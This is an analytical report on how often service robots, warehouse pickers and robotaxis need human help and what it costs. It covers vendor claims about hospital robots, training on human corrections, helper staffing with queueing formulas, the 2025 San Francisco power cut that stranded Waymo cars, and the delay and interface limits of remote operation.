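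When these robots do meet a situation they can't handle, they often ask whoever is nearby for help. Diligent Robotics advertises that Moxi opens doors and takes lifts, but The Hustle reports that it might have to ask someone to press the button for a floor, much like the CoBots.

There is little independent evidence on whether such robots save work. *The translation and implementation of robotics and embodied AI in healthcare* (2025), an editorial, says that companies sell more healthcare robots than researchers evaluate. It also says that many American hospitals have Moxi and TUG, a robot cart made by Aethon, although no peer-reviewed publications had shown that they were useful. This claim is too strong for TUG, because *Use of Robots in Critical Care*, a systematic review, includes a study of it.

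In that study, pharmacy staff called a robot, entered the order of its stops and loaded it, and nurses unloaded it on the wards. The robots carried most medicines, but not controlled drugs or those that patients needed immediately. The average time between the pharmacy receiving an order and dispatching it fell by 29.6%. Technicians spent less time on deliveries and more on other pharmacy work, a gain worth about $14,100 a year by the study's estimate. Nurses and pharmacists were mostly satisfied with the robots' reliability. But nurses were unhappy that they now had to sort and store the medicines, which technicians used to do when they delivered them, so part of the pharmacy's saving came from moving work to the wards. Problems with power supplies and carts also put the robots out of action at times.

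A robot can also make patients wait. *An Assessment of an Inpatient Robotic Nurse Assistant* (2024) studied a ward robot in Singapore that delivered items and measured vital signs. It moved slowly by design and sometimes needed several attempts at a task, and the researchers warned that the waits could disturb patients' rest. Nurses, who had to assign it every task, accepted its slowness for minor deliveries but thought medicines would need a more careful trade-off between speed and reliability.

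Results are better where the route is short and the job is always the same. *Collaborative Robotics, Mobile Platforms, and Total Laboratory Automation in Clinical Diagnostics* (2026), a review, describes a Mayo Clinic pilot in which a robot called Proxie carried specimens between a laboratory's intake and sorting areas. Proxie completed all its tasks without a human escort and had predictable travel times. The review also praises Relay, a delivery robot from the company formerly called Savioke, for working with lift systems, which removes one common reason to ask for help. It warns that much of the evidence on mobile robots in laboratories comes from pilots and vendors, and recommends that laboratories test the reported gains themselves.

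The best-known assessment of Moxi is a case study in three Texas hospitals, published in the American Nurses Association's *Robotics and the Impact on Nursing Practice* (2020). According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospital robots bolstering nurses energy, time*, most of the nurses surveyed said the robot gave them more time to talk with patients who were going home. *Nurse’s Mechanical Helper*, a summary of the study, adds that nurses became more productive and felt less burnt out. But the robots struggled in crowded corridors and could not read expiry dates, so a person had to check them. The association's report acknowledges two limitations, that it studied only one supplier's robot and that the trials were exploratory.

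Vendors and hospitals give much larger numbers, which don't fit together well. Diligent Robotics reports that Moxi made over 27,500 deliveries at Mary Washington Healthcare in Virginia and saved staff over 14,300 hours, or about 31 minutes per delivery. It also reports 13.6 million steps saved, or about 495 per delivery, which would take five minutes to walk at an ordinary pace. A nurse on an errand also waits for lifts and for a colleague to hand things over, but these waits seem unlikely to take the other 26 minutes every time. Pharmacy deliveries at the site took 26 minutes on average, so the company may be counting the robot's trip time as staff time saved, which would make a slower robot appear to save more time.

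The figures from Children's Hospital Los Angeles have a similar problem. In a Children's Hospital Association article (2023), the hospital's chief pharmacy officer says that Moxi saves 20 to 30 minutes per delivery. At that rate, 1,400 deliveries would save 470 to 700 hours, but the article gives 900. It also says the robot travelled 73 miles over the same period, or about 84 metres per delivery, which a person can walk in little more than a minute.

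UT Southwestern cites an estimate that Moxi will give nurses back up to 30% of their shift time. In a twelve-hour shift, that is 3.6 hours, or about seven deliveries per nurse if each delivery saves half an hour. Two robots working nonstop at 26 minutes per delivery can make about 55 deliveries per shift, enough for roughly eight nurses, so two robots can't save that much time for nurses across a whole hospital.

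None of these accounts includes an intervention rate. A total such as the 1.25 million deliveries Moxi has reportedly made shows that hospitals keep using the robot, but not how many of those deliveries needed a nurse to press a button or clear the way. A useful evaluation would time the staff's errands before and after the robot arrives, including loading, unloading and rescues, in every department the robot affects. *Potential of Assistive Robots in Clinical Nursing* (Sommer, Kasbauer and colleagues, 2024) provides the "before" half of such a comparison, with observations of 1,830 transports by nurses over seven days in two rural Bavarian clinics, before any robot took over the work.

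### Turning rescues into training data

Engineers can retrain the software on stored rescues, and with enough of them it should need less help.

Plus One's early case study shows how often a new picking system can need human help and how much retraining can improve its vision model. The company trained the model on about 9,000 images and ran the system in production for 15 weeks. A person had to help in about 23,000 of roughly 36,000 pick cycles, or 64%. The main problem was that the goods on site looked different from those in the training images. Plus One measured the model's accuracy with average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when the software misses items or detects items that aren't there. The model scored 0.95 on images like those it had trained on, but 0.58 on images from the site. After retraining on the helpers' answers, it scored 0.82 on the site images and still scored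 0.95 on the others.

The paper does not report how often the retrained system needed help. Better detection should reduce requests, but an arm can also fail because of its grip. The 1.5% in the later sample is about 40 times lower than the 64% in the case study, which makes a large fall plausible. But the two figures come from different robots at different sites, so they can't show how fast the rate fell at any one site.

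Learning is harder when the person corrects the robot's movements instead of choosing an item. Usually, people first steer the robot through a task, and researchers train software, called a policy, to imitate them. When the policy then controls the robot alone, small errors lead to situations that no demonstration covered, such as a mug hanging crooked in the gripper. A person takes over and steers the robot back, and the system records the correction. The researchers add these recordings to the training data, retrain the policy and repeat the process.

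In *ARMADA*, Yu, Lv and colleagues (2025) tested this on four laboratory tasks: pouring marbles into a bowl, hanging a mug on a holder, putting a mango in a drawer and folding a towel. They started with 50 demonstrations per task and ran three rounds of robot work, retraining after the first two. Their failure detector calls a person when it raises an alarm, so nobody has to watch all the time. The robot then moves back to an earlier point while the person restores the scene, for instance by standing a fallen mug upright. The person demonstrates the step from there.

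ARMADA's intervention rate fell by 23.3 percentage points, compared with 8.8 points for Sirius, an earlier method in which a person watches continuously and the training gives extra weight to human corrections. Because of the rewinding, ARMADA needed more interventions than Sirius in the first round, so its rate had further to fall. The success rate is therefore the better comparison, and ARMADA's rose more than four times as much as Sirius's. Much of that difference came from hanging the mug and folding the towel. Sirius hardly improved on those two tasks, since a mug lying on its side is difficult to recover even for a person with a remote control.

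After retraining, the robot still sometimes misjudged how far a mug had turned or how deeply its gripper held a cup. Yu and colleagues attribute these errors to limits in what the robot can perceive, so more corrections of its movements would not fix them. The failure detector's average accuracy was close to 95%, but in a separate comparison on the mug task it raised an alarm in only 78% of failed runs. People also still had to walk over and reset the scene, which a remote helper cannot do.

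In *HELP*, Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had two people look after twelve robots. One sat at a fixed station with a virtual-reality headset and steered whichever robot needed help. The other walked among the robots to watch them, ordered takeovers with a portable keyboard and put objects back in place. The second person also learned where the robots tended to fail and deliberately set up those situations so that the first could demonstrate how to recover.

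The tasks were loading a refrigerator, loading a laboratory instrument, moving four test tubes and setting a beaker on a stirrer. Success rates rose from 20–55% to 80–95%, but this took a lot of human help. The stirrer task needed 230 human recoveries in one round of training, and each of the others needed between 302 and 652 over two rounds.

After the first round of learning from human recoveries, the robots failed less often but took longer on three of the four tasks, because they had learned to recover from errors rather than avoid them. The researchers therefore used a second model to divide recordings of the robots' unaided work into segments. They kept the segments that made progress or recovered from an error, and discarded those that were idle or led to failure. With the same number of human recoveries, adding the kept segments raised success on the instrument-loading task to 90%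 in the second round, compared with 60% without them. Companies that store every rescue may make those recordings more useful for training by also saving good segments of their robots' unaided work.

The ratio of two people to twelve robots comes from a training session and would be a poor guide to staffing a workplace. At the final success rate and speed, twelve robots loading the instrument would still fail about 56 times an hour. That may suit researchers who want failures to learn from, but a laboratory manager would still need a full-time attendant for the task.

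### When the correction is wrong

Most of these methods assume that the person's correction is worth copying. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption with eight people who had experience steering robots. Each person supervised a simulated robot arm as it learned three tasks, taking over with a hand controller when they saw fit. The researchers scored the people's actions using separately trained software that estimates how close each move brings the robot to success.

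By that measure, the human action was better than the one the robot was about to take in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections. A takeover lasts many moves, and 30.1% of takeovers left the robot further from its goal than when they began. The same people might do better when they demonstrate a task from the start, because someone who takes over inherits a bad position they did not choose. An action in a takeover led to a route about 3.2 times as long as the best one, compared with 1.9 times for demonstrations.

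The participants also stepped in late. A stretch without progress predicted a takeover, but the quality of the robot's latest move hardly did. If engineers train the software to treat the moment just before a takeover as the mistake, they may penalize a harmless move and fail to correct the real error, which happened some seconds earlier.

These percentages probably understate somewhat how well people did. The software scored each task against its own method, so a person who grasped an object from the other side could lose points for a sound plan. The participants also saw the scene through only two camera views and could not rotate the gripper. A crew chief who clicks on a parcel has a much easier job, so the figures are not a good estimate of warehouse helpers' error rate. They are still a reason to filter rescues before training on them.

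Teegavarapu and colleagues propose treating a person's correction as a hint. Their method, Q-OIL, gives the software a small reward for trying what the person did, but judges the result by whether the task succeeds. It withholds that reward from the moves before the takeover, because otherwise the robot would learn to cause takeovers. In tests on a real two-armed robot putting a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack, Q-OIL succeeded in 50% of trials, while the best rival method never completed the task. People controlled the robot for 18% of the training steps with Q-OIL and 25% with its rival. These results come from one laboratory and a small number of trials on a task that is easy for people.

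### New goods, new sites and worn parts

The robots in ARMADA, HELP and Q-OIL had an advantage over warehouse robots because their task stayed the same while they learned it. Yu and colleagues even lined up the objects identically for corresponding trials. In a warehouse, manufacturers change their boxes, shippers change their labels, and packaging gets larger or more colourful before the holidays. Plus One's robots have come across rubbish from packages that had fallen apart and long strips of paper tangled with the parcels. Some of these are so rare that a robot may work for days without seeing one, so examples accumulate slowly.

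The update that teaches a robot to handle a new package always comes some time after the package first appears, and until then people have to help. Suppose a site makes 10,000 picks a day, and 2% of them involve packages that have appeared since the last update. If the robot needs help with 30% of those, it will ask 60 times a day, or on 0.6% of picks, even if it never fails on older packages. Halving the time between updates would roughly halve the number of new packages at any moment, and the robot would ask about 30 times a day. The rate reaches zero only if new packages stop coming or the robot can handle them the first time it sees them.

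Better general-purpose software should reduce that 30%. A model trained on millions of packages elsewhere will encounter fewer unfamiliar ones, so a new site should start well below the 64% of Plus One's early system. This is the best reason to expect the need for help to keep falling, but the laboratory studies hardly test it because their robots each learned only a handful of tasks.

Software updates cannot fix a torn hose or a worn suction cup. Gomez-Terry says the graphics processors in her company's vision computers last four years or less and become incompatible with certain software versions. A large fleet therefore has hardware faults regularly, and the remote helper first sees some of them as a run of bad picks.

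Gomez-Terry now describes human help as a long-term operating model, a firmer position than the company's earlier comparison with training wheels. She argues that as long as people box their own goods and stack their own pallets, they will send robots things nobody foresaw. Her company sells that help, so its records, which covered more than two billion robot picks by June 2026, would be better evidence than its forecast. Yearly intervention rates for the same robots, with the holiday season shown separately, would show whether the need for people is still shrinking or has levelled off.

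## How many robots one person can serve

To decide how many helpers to employ, a company must know how often its robots request help and how long each request takes to handle. It must also know how often many robots will request help at once, which is much harder to predict.

### Neglect time and fan-out

The usual starting point comes from Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*. They define neglect time as how long a robot keeps working acceptably well after a person last attended to it. Their example is a simple robot that drives in a given direction until it meets a tree or a rock. The further apart the obstacles are, the longer a person can leave it alone. Interaction time is how long the person then needs to get the robot going again, including the time spent working out what is wrong. Fan-out is the number of robots one person can serve without the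 robots' work suffering:

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Suppose a delivery robot works for 19 minutes and then needs one minute of help. While it works, the helper can serve 19 other robots for one minute each, so the fan-out is 20.

A longer neglect time isn't always an improvement. Olsen and Goodrich point out that a robot that drives more slowly can be left alone for longer but gets less done. A robot that follows elaborate instructions may run for hours, but the person takes longer to write them. Interaction time also grows with the number of robots, because the person has to remember what each one was doing.

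Researchers still use the idea to choose fleet sizes. In *FleetScape* (2026), which tests an interface for supervising drones, each drone needed a pilot's attention about every 263 seconds. Taking manual control occupied the pilot for about 38 seconds, including five to grasp the situation. *FleetScape* used figures like these to choose fleets of 5, 10 and 15 drones.

Fan-out is an upper limit because it assumes a perfect timetable, in which each robot asks for help just as the helper finishes with the previous one. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, add the time robots spend waiting:

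fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If the delivery robots wait an average of half a minute for an operator, their fan-out falls from 20 to less than 14. Cummings and Mitchell tested the effect of waiting with people who supervised four simulated military drones. Including the waits reduced the predicted number of drones per person by up to 67%, mainly because operators had not noticed that a drone needed attention. The reduction was still 36% when the drones were highly automated and the operator dealt only with exceptions. A robot that asks for help avoids some of this delay, but only for problems that its software detects.

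### When requests arrive at random

Many call centres estimate their staffing with a formula called Erlang C, which gives the chance that a caller has to wait because every agent is busy. *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (Goodall, 2024) applies the formula to the remote operators of driverless cars.

If 100 robots each ask for help three times an hour, for one minute at a time, they send an average of five requests a minute. That is enough to keep five helpers busy, the same number calculated from the fan-out of 20. But some minutes bring two requests and others bring nine. Helpers can't use a quiet minute to answer requests that haven't arrived yet, so five helpers would fall further and further behind.

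Let A be the average number of busy helpers (here 5) and N the number on duty (say 7). The chance of having to wait is

P = X / (1 + A + A²/2! + … + Aᴺ⁻¹/(N−1)! + X), where X = (Aᴺ/N!) × N/(N − A)

In the example, X is about 54.3 and the other terms add up to 113.1, so P is 54.3 / 167.4, or 32%. The mean wait over all requests is P times the length of a request, divided by N − A. That is 0.32 × 60 seconds / 2, or about 10 seconds.

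| Helpers on duty | Mean wait at 300 requests an hour | At 390 (30% more) | At 420 (40% more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | grows without limit | grows without limit | grows without limit |
| 6 | 35 seconds | grows without limit | grows without limit |
| 7 | 10 seconds | 95 seconds | grows without limit |
| 8 | 3 seconds | 19 seconds | 38 seconds |

With seven helpers, 30% more requests make the wait almost ten times as long, because utilisation, the share of the helpers' time spent on requests, rises from 71% to 93%, leaving little time to clear a backlog. With 40% more requests, utilisation reaches 100% and the backlog never clears permanently.

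Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators performed significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. A team of seven helpers is already slightly busier than that on an ordinary day, and the formula doesn't account for tired people answering more slowly or less well.

It also assumes that requests arrive independently at a steady average rate, and that most take less than a minute while a few take much longer. (If every request took exactly a minute, the waits would be roughly half as long.) Finally, it assumes that any free helper can take any request, in order of arrival, and can start the next immediately after finishing one.

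The formula also ignores that a waiting robot sends no new requests, which matters in a fleet of only 100. If each robot requests help three times per hour of work, a fixed-fleet version of the model gives mean waits of about 6 seconds normally, 23 seconds with 30% more requests and 36 seconds with 40% more. The queue therefore doesn't grow indefinitely, but a 40% increase in requests still makes the wait about six times as long. This limit on the queue depends on stopped robots not blocking the others.

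Large teams use their time better than small ones. By the same formula, a single helper with ten of these robots would be idle half the time, but the robots would still wait a minute on average (about 40 seconds with the correction for a fixed fleet). A company with 100 robots and seven helpers gets faster help than this, even though its helpers are busier.

### Staffing ratios that companies and researchers report

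As of 17 February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. But not all the cars are on the road at once. The company says they drive over four million miles a week, which averages about 24,000 miles an hour. If they travel at 15 to 20 miles an hour, about 1,200 to 1,600 are moving at any moment, or 17 to 23 per agent.

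The agents' workload depends on how often the cars request help, which Waymo does not report alongside these figures. *A Data-Informed Analysis of Scalable Supervision for Safety in Autonomous Vehicle Fleets* (2024) cites one remote intervention every 2.5 to 5 miles in San Francisco for Cruise, a former competitor. At that rate, each Waymo agent would receive about 70 to 140 requests an hour. Waymo's staffing can work only if its cars request help less often or its agents usually handle each request in well under a minute.

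Michael Sayre, the head of Cognicept, a Singapore company that sold remote help for other companies' robots, gave a much higher ratio. He said that it takes 300 to 500 robots to keep one person fully employed, according to Communications of the ACM's *Humans Are Needed in the Robotic Loop*, which appears to date from early 2019. Taken literally, this means each robot would need only 7 to 12 seconds of help an hour. But a helper who is busy all the time has a queue that never clears, so a company that staffed its service this way would leave robots waiting. The estimate is still useful for judging whether a company has enough robots to justify hiring someone.

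Sayre argues that a company like his has the advantage of a large team. His first customer, the hotel-robot maker Savioke, had 60 robots, too few to keep a helper of its own busy, whereas Cognicept's 14 operators could serve several companies. In the same article, iRobot co-founder Helen Greiner pointed out that a robot maker that outsources this help loses direct knowledge of when its robots need it, and with it the chance to learn from the failures. The robotics researcher Bilge Mutlu added that operators who keep switching between different types of robot may burn out.

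*Reverse to Advance* (Qiao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that ten laboratory robots would occupy one person for 8.5% to 30.8% of the time, depending on the task. The robots learn difficult tasks, such as putting a disk on a rod, partly from reversed recordings of the easier opposite task, such as taking it off. Each robot normally resets the scene itself, and a person steps in when that fails. The researchers measured one robot and multiplied by ten, without testing whether one person could look after ten. They warn that the averages put no upper limit on how many alerts could come at once or how long robots could wait for help. If alerts came at random and the person was busy 30.8% of the time, about three in ten alerts would come while the person was already busy.

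The measured recovery time per failure is also very short. On the disk task, the automatic reset failed in a fifth of cycles, but the person spent only 21 seconds on recovery over all 60 episodes. A few seconds per failure leaves hardly any time to notice an alert and walk over, so someone attending to ten robots would probably be busier than estimated.

### The San Francisco power cut

All these ratios describe ordinary days. On Saturday 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco, and many of Waymo's cars needed help that evening. Waymo and the city later gave separate accounts to the state regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission.

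A Waymo car is designed to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. Sometimes the car also sends a remote agent a request to confirm that it may cross, and waits for the answer. Waymo (2026) told the commission that this caused no notable problems in the first hours of the power cut. At about 3 p.m., the company began returning cars to their depot because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above normal and agents took longer to answer, so some cars stayed at dark junctions and added to the congestion. At about 5:55 p.m., Waymo suspended its ride service and stepped up its efforts to park the cars or call them back. It does not explain why requests surged some five hours after the first lights failed.

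829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer that met the regulator's definition of a car unable to proceed without outside assistance. After over 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. After the others, up to 64, somebody had to fetch the car, although Waymo notes that some of those cars were parked out of the way of traffic.

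The 96% does not measure how long the cars stood still, since a two-minute stop and a forty-minute one both count as resolved if the car eventually drives on. The city cannot see the durations or locations because Waymo treats them as confidential. But SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), written with the city's police, fire and emergency departments, describes some of the consequences of these stops.

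Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, for a total of two hours and 36 minutes. One city worker was on the line for 53 minutes, mostly on hold. An ambulance sent at 5:14 p.m. met a disabled Waymo car on the way and arrived 40 minutes late. Another car blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building. A dispatcher who had called to get it removed was still on hold 21 minutes after the city first told the robotaxi companies to avoid the area. The city counted 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Most reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service, which stops new trips but doesn't free cars already waiting for an answer.

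Waymo objects that some of the 1,593 stops had causes other than dark signals, such as erratic drivers, heavier traffic because of the power cut, or an ordinary wait behind another vehicle. It also argues that nobody can be certain a car needed an agent's help during a given stop unless an expert reviews it. The city concedes that its records can't clearly separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut. The total is therefore a poor measure of how many cars got stuck at dark lights. But the blocked ambulance and the 53-minute call do not depend on the total, and Waymo acknowledges that slow answers contributed to the congestion.

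Waymo's first public account, *Autonomously navigating the real world*, reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The cars could therefore often manage without a long delay. Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution early on, when it had far fewer cars, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. The same rule produces more simultaneous requests as the fleet grows.

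### One cause, many requests

Erlang C assumes that robots request help independently of one another. A power cut violates that assumption because hundreds of cars need help with the same problem at once. In a warehouse, a new promotional wrapper or a faulty software update can cause every picking arm to need help, and a failed wireless network can stop all the delivery robots in a hospital.

Suppose all 100 robots in the earlier example stop at once and each needs one minute of help. The seven helpers can answer seven requests a minute, so the last robots wait 14 minutes, and the average wait is almost seven minutes instead of ten seconds. These 100 requests add only 1.4% to the 7,200 that the helpers handle in an ordinary day, so a manager who looks only at the average daily workload would see almost no change.

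*Beyond Safety Drivers* (Daw, Hampshire and Pender, 2019) presents a staffing method for requests that arrive in batches. It models the backlog like water in a reservoir, which jumps when a batch arrives and then drains as helpers work through it. The company chooses enough helpers that the backlog rarely exceeds what they can handle at once. In the paper, a batch comes from a single car that sends many possible future situations to many helpers at the same time. The principle also applies to batches caused by a shared fault, but a company would have to estimate how large those batches might be, and past records are little help if the largest has not happened yet.

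Goodall cites an estimate that 19,072 remote operators working in shifts could support all driving in the United States if cars needed five minutes of help once every 397 hours, which was Waymo's rate in Californian tests in 2018. But about 147,000 vehicles are on the road in Boston alone at any given moment, and if all of them needed a remote driver at once, the operators for the entire country could not keep up.

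Stopped vehicles can also create new requests. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith noticed in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking others. Helping the second car in such a line achieves nothing until the first one moves. Smith speculated that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests could compound the delays beyond what a staff shortage alone would cause.

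### What a company can do about it

**Spare staff** help most with ordinary fluctuations in requests. In the worked example, when requests rise by 30%, adding an eighth helper cuts the mean wait from 95 seconds to 19. Spare staff help much less when all the robots need help at once. Even with 14 helpers, twice the normal number, the last of 100 robots would wait seven minutes, and half of the helpers would have nothing to do on most days.

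A company can also handle more requests with the same staff by letting each person work on several at once. *Introducing ROADS* (2025), which compares ways of guiding automated vehicles through road works, found this feasible within limits, and participants were more satisfied handling two requests at a time than one. But the participants were alert and rested, and a helper late in a shift during a citywide emergency may not be.

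**Triage** changes who waits but adds no capacity. A car blocking an ambulance should get help before one at an empty junction, even if its request came later. *Control Center Framework for Teleoperation Support of Automated Vehicles on Public Roads* (2025) gives this job to a fleet manager, who watches the whole fleet and passes cases to operators. Each operator handles one vehicle at a time, and a field worker goes out if remote help fails. The framework separates the roles because understanding one vehicle's situation takes too much attention for the same person to also watch the fleet. Neither filing gives the order in which Waymo's agents responded to the cars, so it is unclear how much a better order would have helped in San Francisco.

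Robots can make some of the decisions about which problems go to the operator. *Cooperative Queuing Policies for Effective Human-Multi-Robot Interaction* (Raeissi and Farinelli, 2018) simulated five water-monitoring boats with one operator. Each boat learned when to join the queue and when to carry on without help, based on its problem and the length of the queue. Carrying on led to failure in 90% of cases when the battery was low, but in only 20% when the boat might lose its connection. The boats' total idle time was up to 68% lower than when every boat always joined the queue and the operator took them in order. If every boat had asked for help, the operator would have been busy about 93% of the time, so there were long waits to avoid. Failures also only delayed the boats, whereas a car that wrongly carries on through a junction can hurt someone.

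**Asking fewer needless questions** applies the same idea to ordinary software. In the earlier parcel example, the break-even point was a 4% chance of error. If a long queue raises the cost of a question from 10 cents to 50, the break-even point rises to 12%. Most software with a fixed confidence threshold would keep asking at 4%, and each borderline question would delay another robot's urgent one. Because the stakes are high for a robotaxi, the company should remove a confirmation step only after checking how often agents' answers prevented a mistake.

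**Instructions for a whole region** replace hundreds of identical requests with one decision. Waymo says it can now mark an area as blacked out, which gives its cars more context at dark signals and reduces the number of requests. It has also added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, so that staff can react sooner. The marking should help more, because staff still have to handle the surge after an alert. But if someone marks the wrong area, or power returns to part of a marked area, all the cars there share the wrong information, so each one still has to check the light in front of it.

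**A stop that does not block others** limits the harm when other measures fail. A warehouse robot can wait in a marked bay instead of in the aisle, and a delivery robot can stand against the wall of a hospital corridor. A car needs a free space at the kerb and must be able to reach it without help. Smith has argued for years that the official definition of a safe stop for road vehicles, the minimal risk condition, should include a minimum standard. In his view, a car that pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not has failed to meet that standard.

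Such a stop is worth the engineering effort even for a company with plenty of helpers. Spare staff, triage and new regional instructions all depend on a connection to the robots, and a large power cut may also take down the mobile network.

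## Operating a robot from a distance

A helper can take a few seconds to answer a robot's question because the robot waits, but an operator steering a moving robot doesn't have that time. The robot keeps moving while its images travel to the operator and the commands travel back, so even a short delay can cause a collision.

### From the camera to the brakes

The robot's cameras record the scene, and an onboard computer compresses the images so that they can be sent over a wireless network. A computer at the operator's desk decompresses and displays them. The operator sees an obstacle, decides what to do and moves a wheel, pedal or joystick. The command travels back over the network, the robot brakes or turns, and its cameras record the result.

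Latency is the delay between something happening at the robot and the operator seeing it, or between the operator sending a command and the robot receiving it. A robot moving at 10 mph covers about 4.5 metres a second, so if the video arrives 300 milliseconds late, the robot is 1.3 metres ahead of where the operator sees it before the operator has reacted.

Suppose the operator then takes one second to react, and the command takes 80 milliseconds to arrive. The total delay t is 1.38 seconds. If the robot brakes at a = 3 metres per second squared, a moderate rate for a car, the distance it needs to stop from a speed v is

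d = v × t + v² / 2a

| Speed | Distance covered in 300 milliseconds | Distance needed to stop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 mph | 0.13 m | 0.65 m |
| 3 mph (walking pace) | 0.4 m | 2.2 m |
| 10 mph | 1.3 m | 9.5 m |
| 25 mph | 3.4 m | 36 m |

A driver sitting in the car would also need a second to react, and would stop from 10 mph in 7.8 metres. The connection delay adds another 1.7 metres for a remote driver.

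Delay also makes steering harder. An operator who turns the wheel and sees no effect for a third of a second may turn it further, and the robot then swings too far. The correction comes late as well, so the robot can start to weave. People can get used to a steady delay, but a varying one is harder to allow for.

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on the remote staff of American driverless-car companies, cites 2019 research by Neumeier and colleagues suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. The report adds that neither research nor federal standards have established a limit on delay for remote assistance. A car that waits for advice can tolerate more delay than one driven remotely, but the scene may change before the advice arrives.

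### What the picture leaves out

A remote operator also lacks most of what a driver feels and hears. The missing cues listed in *Guiding, not Driving* (Tener and Lanir, 2025) include the forces on the vehicle, the slope of the road, the resistance of the pedals and the surrounding sounds. Operators also struggle to judge depth, speed and acceleration from video. When a wheel climbs a kerb, which a driver would feel, a remote operator may see only a slight tilt in the picture.

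Some robots restore part of what an operator would sense in person. The Model-T, a humanoid that two Japanese convenience-store chains tried in 2020, had a pilot who wore a virtual-reality headset and gloves that reproduced the feel of the products in the robot's hands. Microphones and headphones let the pilot talk with people in the shop, according to a CNN article quoted in Super Punch's *From 2020, an article about remotely operated humanoid robots stacking shelves* (2024). This feedback has to arrive on time, because if the gloves signal contact late, the robot may already have crushed the product.

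Operators usually join late and, as Tener and Lanir point out, may not know what led the vehicle into its current position. In *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles*, Wolf and Diermeyer (2025) asked nine experts to set out the steps of a remote session, including the handovers from the software to the person and back. Handing control back can also be confusing. In an earlier project, 15 people monitored ten automated trucks and helped with five events. They complained that they couldn't see all around the truck and didn't know when it could take over again. Tener and Lanir's design therefore always shows whether the vehicle, a remote assistant or a remote driver is in control.

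### Steering, pointing or choosing

An operator can avoid much of the delay by leaving the movement to the robot. The operator might draw a path, place a few waypoints for the robot to connect, or choose from several paths the software generates.

Shi, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles*, distinguish remote assistance from remote driving by how the vehicle's software processes the operator's input. Researchers still disagree about where to draw the line. Some count drawing a path for the car as remote driving, but *Introducing ROADS* counts it as assistance because the car still controls its speed and avoids collisions. The person drawing the path still decides where the car goes, so a company that says its staff only give advice may be understating their role.

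*Introducing ROADS* compared these three methods in an experiment with 23 people with no experience of remote control. Participants had two minutes to guide between one and four simulated cars through road works at the same time. If they did not zoom out, they had to draw at least ten paths per car, enter waypoints seven times, or choose a suggested path three times.

| How participants guided the car | Usability (0 to 100, higher is better) | Workload (20-point scale, lower is better) |
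|---|---|---|
| Chose a suggested path | 82.5 | 6.1 |
| Placed waypoints | 65.2 | 8.0 |
| Drew a path | 58.5 | 9.7 |

Cars also stayed closest to the middle of their lanes when participants chose suggested paths. When four cars needed help at once, participants missed many more requests when drawing paths than when using the other methods. On the study's satisfaction scale, where lower scores mean greater satisfaction, participants were most satisfied when choosing a path, and less satisfied with two requests than with one.

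The experiment favored suggested paths because the software could always propose a usable one. A real car may need help precisely because it can't find a way through, and the operator then has to place waypoints or draw a path. The experiment also left out latency, which would probably have hurt drawing most because that method needs the most corrections, but the experiment didn't measure by how much.

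Tener and Lanir tested spoken-style commands such as "bypass from left", which an operator selects on a tablet. Fourteen experienced teleoperators used their 175-screen prototype to deal with a police roadblock, heavy traffic and an obstacle in the road. Wolf and Diermeyer describe the results as good for usability and fairly positive for acceptance. But the participants clicked through prepared screens, so the study does not show whether a real car would carry out the commands well. The design also depends on the car usually being able to identify what is blocking it, because the software uses this to choose which commands to offer.

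### Pavements and drinks refrigerators

Small delivery robots have used waypoints in ordinary service. In 2019, the San Francisco Chronicle reported that Kiwibot's food-delivery robots in Berkeley followed waypoints from workers in Colombia, who sent new instructions every five to ten seconds and could each handle up to three robots. At walking pace, a robot covers roughly 7 to 13 metres between instructions. It travels only 40 centimetres during a 300-millisecond delay, which hardly matters if the robot stops for pedestrians by itself.

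Telexistence, the Tokyo company behind the Model-T, has moved from full remote control to occasional human intervention. Its later robot, the TX SCARA, is an arm that restocks refrigerated shelves with bottles and cans. The company says the robot handles up to 1,000 items a day and relies almost completely on its own software, according to Robotics & Automation News' *Telexistence to install AI re-stocking robots in 300 convenience stores across Japan*. South China Morning Post's *Robot shelf-stackers replace human workers at FamilyMart stores in Japan* reports that a person takes over when the software fails or an item is out of place.

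Human Progress' *Japanese Convenience Stores Are Hiring Robots Run by Workers in the Philippines*, which quotes the news site Rest of World, describes about 60 Astro Robotics employees in Manila who monitor robots in more than 300 shops around the clock. When a robot drops a can, one of them puts on a headset and uses joysticks to help recover it.

Outsource Accelerator's *Filipino teleoperators fuel Japan’s retail AI boom* reports that the robots falter about 4% of the time and that each operator manages up to 50 of them. If every robot needed an operator for 4% of its working hours, 50 robots would keep two people busy. The figures fit together better if the robots need help with 4% of the items. At 1,000 items a day per robot, 50 robots would need help 2,000 times a day, or every 43 seconds. That leaves very little time to put on a headset and recover a can, so 50 is probably a maximum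 for quiet periods. If the 60 employees work in three equal shifts and each shop has one robot, each person on duty would manage about 15 robots and get a request about every two and a half minutes.

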